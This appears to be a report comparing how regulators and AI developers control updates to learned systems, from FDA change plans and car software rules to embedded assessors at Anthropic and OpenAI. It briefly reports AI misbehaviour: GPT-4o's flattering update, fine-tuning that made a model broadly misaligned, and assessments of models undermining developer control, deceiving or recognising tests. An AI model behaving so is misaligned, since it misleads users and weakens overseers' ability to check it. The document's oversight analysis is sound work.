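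McNemar's measure for these results is (8 − 2)² / 10 = 3.6, slightly below 3.84, the threshold for reasonable evidence of a real improvement. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report that their own McNemar test found no difference at all. They seem to have compared how many patients each version flagged, 63 in both cases, rather than how many each got right.

The plan required the new version to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old one on either measure, after allowing for chance, and version 2 passed easily. That margin is generous for a program that catches 41% of cases, and an update that lost several points could also pass. Every version must also meet fixed minimums of 30% sensitivity and 80% specificity, which limits how far performance could fall over a series of such updates.

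The test also had the weaknesses of the original one. Imvaria reused the old scans from the original test. Version 2 was no better than version 1 for patients whose lungs still worked well, detecting only 11.8% of cases in that group. None of this breaks the plan's rules. An authorised plan can carry the limitations of the original evidence forward to each new version, leaving the follow-up study to resolve them.

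### How often companies use change plans

Few companies have a plan like Imvaria's. The fullest count is in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026). According to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), the researchers found that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan. They call this a possible "missed opportunity" and say the barriers to using these plans are still unidentified. One may be that a company has to know what it will want to change, and how to test it, before the product is on the market. Some companies may also not intend to retrain their models.

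Use of predetermined change control plans is growing in radiology, the largest field for AI-enabled devices. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans by April 2026. The FDA cleared 22 of them in 2025. It authorised 335 AI-enabled devices of all kinds that year, according to Baser's *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (2026).

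Only part of these plans is public. Among the 43 devices Dabek and colleagues found, 90% had a public list of permitted changes, but only 74% had a public description of how users would be told about them. Most companies that described this relied on changes to the label or instructions. Only 30% promised to contact users directly, and 18% promised release notes. According to the radiology preprint, no public summary described continuous monitoring or specified how much a device's performance would have to drift before the company retrained it. Companies may have given the FDA this information privately, but a hospital choosing between products cannot compare it.

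### Aircraft: approve the frozen model

European aviation regulators have concentrated on models that stop learning before approval. In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that it covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work together with them (Level 2). The proposal is general, and Bailey's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to fit the first into the rules for each branch of aviation.

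EASA had already published a 283-page concept paper on the same two levels. It covers models that engineers train and freeze before approval, and leaves learning in service for later.

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are preparing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for aircraft equipment that uses machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The draft likewise assumes that the model does not learn in flight. EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives a target date of June 2027 for a separate report on reinforcement learning, which will examine gaps in the standard.

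Under this approach, a retrained model is a new version, and the ordinary European rules for changing an aircraft's design apply. The company responsible for the design classifies each change as minor or major. If EASA has approved the company's design organisation, the company can usually approve minor changes itself, while major ones generally go to EASA. A minor change must have no appreciable effect on characteristics such as reliability and how the aircraft operates. This would be hard to show for a retrained network without repeating most of the tests.

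EASA acknowledges in a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, that systems that learn from data may be sensitive to model updates. It adds that engineers may be unable to describe these systems' behaviour fully through requirements.

### Cars: a number for the approved software

UN Regulation 156 governs software updates for road vehicles in the countries that apply it, including Japan and the members of the European Union. The EU has required it for new types of vehicle since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024. It makes no special provision for machine learning, but it defines software as digital data and instructions, so a driving model's weights count as software. It also treats a change to configuration parameters as an update, so the Shuttle's I-loads would have come under the same rule as its code.

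A vehicle manufacturer must first show an approval authority that it has a reliable system for managing updates. The authority then issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must work out which vehicles the update suits, whether it affects any system that needed official approval, and whether it adds or changes functions. The manufacturer must also record the software versions before and after the update.

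The vehicle's approved software has an identifier called an RXSWIN, short for "RX software identification number". The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so software relevant to Regulation 79, on steering, would have an R79SWIN. An inspector can read the identifier through a standard connection in the car and ask the manufacturer which software versions belong to it.

The manufacturer has to change the RXSWIN only if an update is large enough to need an extended or new approval. Two cars with the same RXSWIN may therefore have different weights in their driving models, as long as the manufacturer has judged that the difference does not affect the approval. Making that judgement is the hard part for a learned model. An inspector can use the RXSWIN to identify which approval applies, but needs the manufacturer's records to find out exactly what is running.

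The regulation requires that, before a car installs an over-the-air update, its user be able to learn the update's purpose, what it will change, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable. Afterwards, the user must be told whether it worked. If an update fails, the car must return to the earlier version or go into a safe state.

### The EU AI Act: changes planned in advance

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest product rules to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. In some cases an outside body does this.

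The provider has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Selling the recruitment software to schools for marking exams would be a substantial modification even if the weights stayed the same. A customer who makes such a modification takes over the provider's duties.

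For systems that keep learning after sale, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's plan, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how much detail the description needs. A description such as "monthly retraining on new applications" might be enough, or the provider might have to state the data, the tests and the largest permitted drop in accuracy. Medical companies face a further complication because the EU's medical device rules have no directly equivalent concept.

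These questions have had little practical effect so far. After an amendment in July 2026, the duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. A system already on the market before the relevant date generally comes under these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An owner could avoid the duties by leaving an old system unchanged, but its faults may then remain unfixed.

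Since August 2025, the Act has imposed separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. For most models, the company's duties concern documentation and copyright, and cover only the modification. If the original was one of the most powerful models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk, the company also has to assess and reduce the risks of the modified model.

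Very few modifications are that large. A rough rule is that training takes six operations per weight for each token. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model with 100 billion weights on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each:

6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10⁶ = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a third of which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The fine-tuning would use less than a millionth of that. Yet GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on sets of 6,000 bad answers. The Commission's threshold is easy to check and spares small companies from documenting every minor adjustment, but it is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed.

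### California and the developers' own rules

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers companies that train frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning by the developer counts towards the total. By the time a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, it must publish a report with details such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

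The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires the large developers to publish a safety framework that includes their own method for deciding when a modification is big enough to need a new report. They must review the framework every year and publish any important change to it, with their reasons, within 30 days. Violations can cost up to $1 million each.

The frameworks mostly look for increases in capability.

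- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025, covers new frontier models and agents that substantially advance what AI can do. It also covers a significant change in how an existing model is deployed, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its version of September 2025, requires a further assessment of a later version if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.
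- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2025 versions, required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power in risky subjects, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Version 3, from February 2026, relies more on risk reports every three to six months.

These triggers suit dangers that come from greater capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They would be less likely to catch an update like the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which made the model more flattering but not much more capable. OpenAI covers such faults in separate release rules.

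Anthropic's six-month rule counted improvements since the last full assessment, so a developer could not avoid reassessment by dividing a large change into many small ones, as it could under a threshold applied to each update separately.

### Four points of comparison

| Rules | What identifies a version | Who decides that a change is large | What the company retests | Who hears about the change |
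|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | The device's version and, for many devices, a new unique identifier | The manufacturer, within limits the FDA has authorised | The changed function and the device as a whole, against the original and latest versions | Users, mainly through the label |
| European aviation | The approved design and software configuration | The design company, with EASA approving most major changes | Whatever the change affects | Aircraft operators, through technical documents |
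| UN Regulation 156 | The RXSWIN and the manufacturer's records | The manufacturer first, then the approval authority | The approved systems that the update affects | The vehicle's user, before and after an over-the-air update |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A version in the technical documentation | The provider, sometimes with an outside body | All the requirements, after a substantial modification | Business users, whose instructions must list the planned changes |
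| California's SB 53 | The model and its release date | The developer, by its own published method | No test that the law specifies | The public, if the developer considers the modification substantial |

In every case, the company that made the change is the first to judge its size. The main difference is what happens if that judgement is wrong. The FDA sees a manufacturer's pass marks in advance, so an inspector can check whether the manufacturer followed them. A California developer uses a method it wrote itself, and outsiders may not know there was an update to ask about.

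The rules also differ in how much of the served configuration they cover. The FDA, EASA and the UN regulate whole products, and the EU's high-risk rules apply to whole systems, so a new setting or filter can count as a change even if the weights stay the same. SB 53 and the EU's duties for general-purpose models are based on the model. When xAI accidentally restored old instructions to Grok's prompt in July 2025, the chatbot's behaviour changed overnight without any new training. The same mistake in a medical device would have been an unauthorised change to the product, but a rule that measures modifications by computing power would not have counted it.

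## What release discipline would learned systems need?

Release control for a learned system has to cover the whole served configuration, because Grok's accident of July 2025 happened without any change to its weights. It would need eight steps, and regulators, engineers or AI companies already recommend or practise some version of each. Applying them to learned systems also requires some inference from past failures.

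| Step | Existing recommendation or practice | Inference from earlier cases |
|---|---|---|
| List every part in a manifest | EASA ties evidence to a known version and range of data | The list should include prompts, filters, routing and hardware, since changes to such parts altered Grok's and Claude's answers |
| Give each part an owner and an approval rule | NASA made the owners of I-loads audit them | Someone must also own the whole process, as nobody did on the Titan |
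| Tie each class of change to tests | FDA change plans do this for medical devices | A prompt edit needs as much testing as new code, given the harm from Claude Code's word limit |
| Test the exact configuration served | Craig tells rocket teams to "Test Like You Fly" | Tests should go through the same servers as customers' requests, because Anthropic's routing error affected only some requests |
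| Compare the approved version with the live one | The Shuttle's contractors compared the orbiter's tapes with their own builds | The comparison should include all the text that reaches the model |
| Release in stages | Anthropic promises this for some changes to Claude Code | Users' approval is not enough, since GPT-4o's early users liked the flattering version |
| Rehearse the return to the old version | UN Regulation 156 requires cars to recover from a failed update | The owner should time the return, which took OpenAI about 24 hours |
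| Set conditions that end the approval | Srivastava gives each piece of evidence an expiry date | A new environment should also end it, as Ariane 5's trajectory should have done for Ariane 4's software |

### The manifest and its owners

A manifest identifies each part exactly. For a file, the usual identifier is a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, so changing one character of a prompt changes its hash. The owner can write down the chip type and the sampling settings. Web search has no fixed contents, so the manifest can only list the sites the model may search and note that their text may change.

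A customer of a hosted model will have to leave several entries blank. Showing these gaps is better than omitting them, because each one is an assumption in the assurance argument.

The person who writes a change should not also approve it. This rule alone would not have prevented Grok's July 2025 accident, so approval should apply to the finished prompt, however it was produced. If the prompt's hash differs from the one in the manifest, the release stops.

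### Matching tests to changes

A release process should classify changes by the claims they could affect. The number of characters altered and the computing power used are poor guides. Four classes would cover most cases.

- Some changes should never reach the model, such as a new colour for a button. A computer can check that the model still receives the same text.
- A new serving library or chip should leave the answers alone but might not. Testers compare old and new answers and read those that differ.
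- New weights or an edited system prompt can alter any answer, so testers rerun every test of behaviour.
- A new group of users or a new purpose requires the owner to review the claims themselves before choosing tests.

If the owner is unsure which class a change belongs to, they should choose the one that requires more testing. Small changes can also add up, as they did before STS-41D, so after a set number of them the owner should rerun all the tests.

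The tests must use the version that will go into service. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving outside testers early checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during development. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model had also received the final launch candidates. Early access leaves more time to fix faults, but the results may not apply after further training.

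An agent combines a model with other software that lets the model carry out tasks, so even a test of the final weights can miss what that software does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a warning about this from Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face.

### After approval

A separate team should read the configuration directly from the live machines and compare it with the manifest. The Shuttle's independent launch-day team lacked the data to do this. The team should also keep checking after release, because a later software update could change the prompt again.

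To be able to return to an old version, the owner has to keep its weights, prompt and serving software, and machines that can run them. The new version may have stored notes in memory that the old one cannot read or would use differently, so a rehearsal of the return should include a copy of the current memory.

Approval might end on a set date, when failures in use exceed a limit, or when the live configuration stops matching the manifest. The owner must decide beforehand what will happen when approval ends, because switching off a system that people depend on can also be dangerous.

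### Three changes to a hospital advice system

Suppose a hospital runs an open-weight model on its own server to answer nurses' questions about medicines. The hospital uses a repeatable serving mode, so the same question always gets the same answer. It makes four claims in its assurance argument.

| Claim | Evidence for the approved version | New weights | Prompt edit | New serving library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
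| At most 0.2% of answers about doses contain a dangerous error | 1,500 questions, no dangerous errors | Rerun | Rerun | Compare answers and mark those that differ |
| The system fails to call for a doctor in at most 1% of urgent cases | 300 cases, no failures | Rerun | Rerun first | Compare answers and mark those that differ |
| The system cannot change a prescription | Its account can only read records | Automatic check | Automatic check | Automatic check |
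| Staff can rerun a recorded question and get the same answer | 200 questions, all identical | Rerun | Keep | Rerun |

The first two limits come from the 3/n rule. A pharmacist needs about two minutes to mark an answer, so marking all 1,800 takes about 60 hours.

The new weights raise the number of correct answers about doses from 1,380 to 1,410 out of 1,500. They fix 60 answers and break 30, which gives a McNemar statistic of (60 − 30)² / 90 = 10, so the improvement is probably real. But one of the 30 broken answers recommends ten times the right dose for a child. That one dangerous error in 1,500 answers raises the 95% upper limit on the dangerous error rate to about 0.32%, above the permitted 0.2%.

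The hospital keeps the old weights. It should not keep adding questions until the figure happens to fall below 0.2%, because that would give the model repeated chances to pass. If the developer corrects the fault, the hospital needs fresh questions for the next test.

Next, nurses complain that the answers are too long, and someone proposes adding a 60-word limit to the prompt. Short answers are most likely to lose their warnings, so testers start with the 300 urgent cases. Nine answers (3%) no longer tell the nurse to call a doctor, so the hospital rejects the edit after ten hours of marking, without running the dose questions. A revised line that exempts warnings would be a new edit and need both sets of tests.

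The new serving library should give faster answers. Testers put the same 1,800 questions to the old and new versions and use a computer to compare the answers, of which 1,260 are identical. The pharmacists' marks for those answers still apply. The pharmacists read the other 540 in 18 hours and find no dangerous errors or missed referrals to a doctor. The testers then repeat some questions at the hospital's peak traffic, since serving faults may appear only under particular conditions. They also rerun 200 questions recorded on the new version, and every answer matches the recorded one.

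The hospital approves the library for one ward and keeps the old version ready. If nurses there ask 100 questions a day, they will get 3,000 answers in 30 days. A fault that affects one answer in 1,000 has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in that time, but a nurse still has to notice it. The hospital must also keep the old library for investigations, because the new one cannot reproduce all the old answers.

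### Objections to freezing

Some faults do harm every hour, but fully testing a fix may take weeks. The owner can often return to the old version or switch off a feature instead, and can test both options in advance. If neither would work, the owner could approve a fix after short tests of the most dangerous behaviour. That approval would expire after, say, three days unless the fix passed the remaining tests. The time limit fails when the old version has the same fault and users cannot do without the service, because the owner must then choose between running a version with a known fault and keeping a fix that has passed only the short tests.

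Another objection is that the world changes while the model stays the same. A new medicine may come into use, or doctors may learn that an old dose is unsafe. The hospital can put such facts in the guidelines the model looks up, and give those documents their own owner and tests. The facts can then be updated often without retraining. This works less well if the model has to recognise a new kind of problem, or if it misreads the new document. At some point, keeping the old weights will be riskier than replacing them.

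The staff time needed for testing is a serious problem at the present pace of release. Marking four full tests a year would take the hospital's pharmacists 240 hours. Cursor can release a new version of its coding model every five hours, and if the hospital tested releases that often, its pharmacists would have to spend 288 hours a day marking.

Automation can reduce the work. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes a method that replays earlier conversations through a new model before release, with privacy protections. OpenAI reports that this improved its estimates of how models would behave after launch and made the models less likely to recognise a test. But old conversations don't contain new kinds of request, and an automatic grader may miss errors that the model also misses.

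Releasing less often would also cut the cost, but competition makes this difficult. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reports that METR was concerned about how little time it had to test o3 and another OpenAI model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals. Shared rules would help, but only if companies followed them.

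Release control also cannot supply a missing specification. OpenAI could have matched every file in April 2025 and still released a flattering GPT-4o, because no required test measured flattery. The problem is harder for more capable models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as a future goal, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to predict. OpenAI's later proposal for shared safety checks also leaves open where the first threshold lies and how a developer would pass it.

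The best reply to this objection is that the owner can improve the process after each failure by adding a test for the new fault and looking for similar ones, as the Shuttle's contractor did. The owner can also let experts block a release when something seems wrong. These measures do nothing for the people harmed before anyone recognises the fault, so controlling versions cannot fully answer the objection.

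Customers cannot inspect a hosted model, but they can ask for a pinned version and notice of changes, and they can run the inexpensive tests that detect some updates. A provider could also give them a signed manifest for each version, but the signature would prove only who signed it. Customers without access to the servers could not check whether the manifest is true.

### Where freezing is practical

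Freezing works best for a narrow model on a device. Fibresolve, the lung-scan program, gives one of two results, so its maker could count every disagreement between two versions. If a model of this kind runs on a fixed chip without memory or web access, a manifest can list nearly everything that determines its output. A different scanner or group of patients could still invalidate the tests, so the approval needs to state what would end it.

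The owner of a general assistant can freeze its weights and prompt but cannot list everything users will ask. The search results and stored memories the assistant uses may also change every day. The owner can so make stronger claims about particular uses, such as answering questions from an approved set of documents, than about the assistant as a whole.

Agents are harder still, because they act on websites and programs that other people control. Testers can make the firmest claims about limits set outside the model. For example, if an agent can prepare a payment but only a person can send it, testers can check that limit without predicting what the agent will attempt. Such limits protect only against actions that somebody thought to restrict, so the owner still has to monitor the agent.

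OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out a similar combination. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes, computing environments with restricted access to other systems. It adds alignment tests and close monitoring when its staff use a model, and protections against misuse and misalignment when the public uses it.

### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to give outsiders access that customers lack. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a six-person team from METR would have "employee-like access", similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. OpenAI announced a more limited programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

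| Assessor | Company | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would detect it |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run so far, and the quality of monitoring |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of selected internal tests for problems such as deception |
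| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models and the monitoring of training |

The OpenAI assignments vary in length and access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, with access to a few models, records of earlier tests and safety case documents. Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, though it will send its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

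*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", so updates to released products do not appear to be a main subject of this work. Transluce may find weaknesses in tests that OpenAI also uses for later updates, but that would not check each update or the configuration that customers receive.

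The arrangement at Anthropic could cover more. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026), about another planned group of evaluators, says that embedded staff can follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys models, which could include updates to a public model. But METR's first report from inside the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier exercise as an assessment of whole companies, designed to be repeated periodically rather than at each release. On that schedule, a faulty update could be in use for months before the next review.

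The assessors' announced powers are to examine, report and advise, whereas NASA's safety office had a vote on the Shuttle's software control board. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions within agreed categories and decides what falls into them. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's first report. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that Anthropic had made redactions.

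In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics of OpenAI's programme said the assessors' access was too narrow. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Assessors with that access would be well placed to learn about a small change that nobody had reported as a new release. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen.

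Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint misses dangers that arise earlier, inside the company. The same tests can also come too early for customers, because the provider may later change the prompt, filters or serving software.

Assessors could help with this without reviewing every update. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove developers' safety claims. One such claim could be that customers are using the configuration that passed the company's tests. Six people could check this on unannounced days by reading the configuration from a random sample of live servers and comparing it with the approved manifest.
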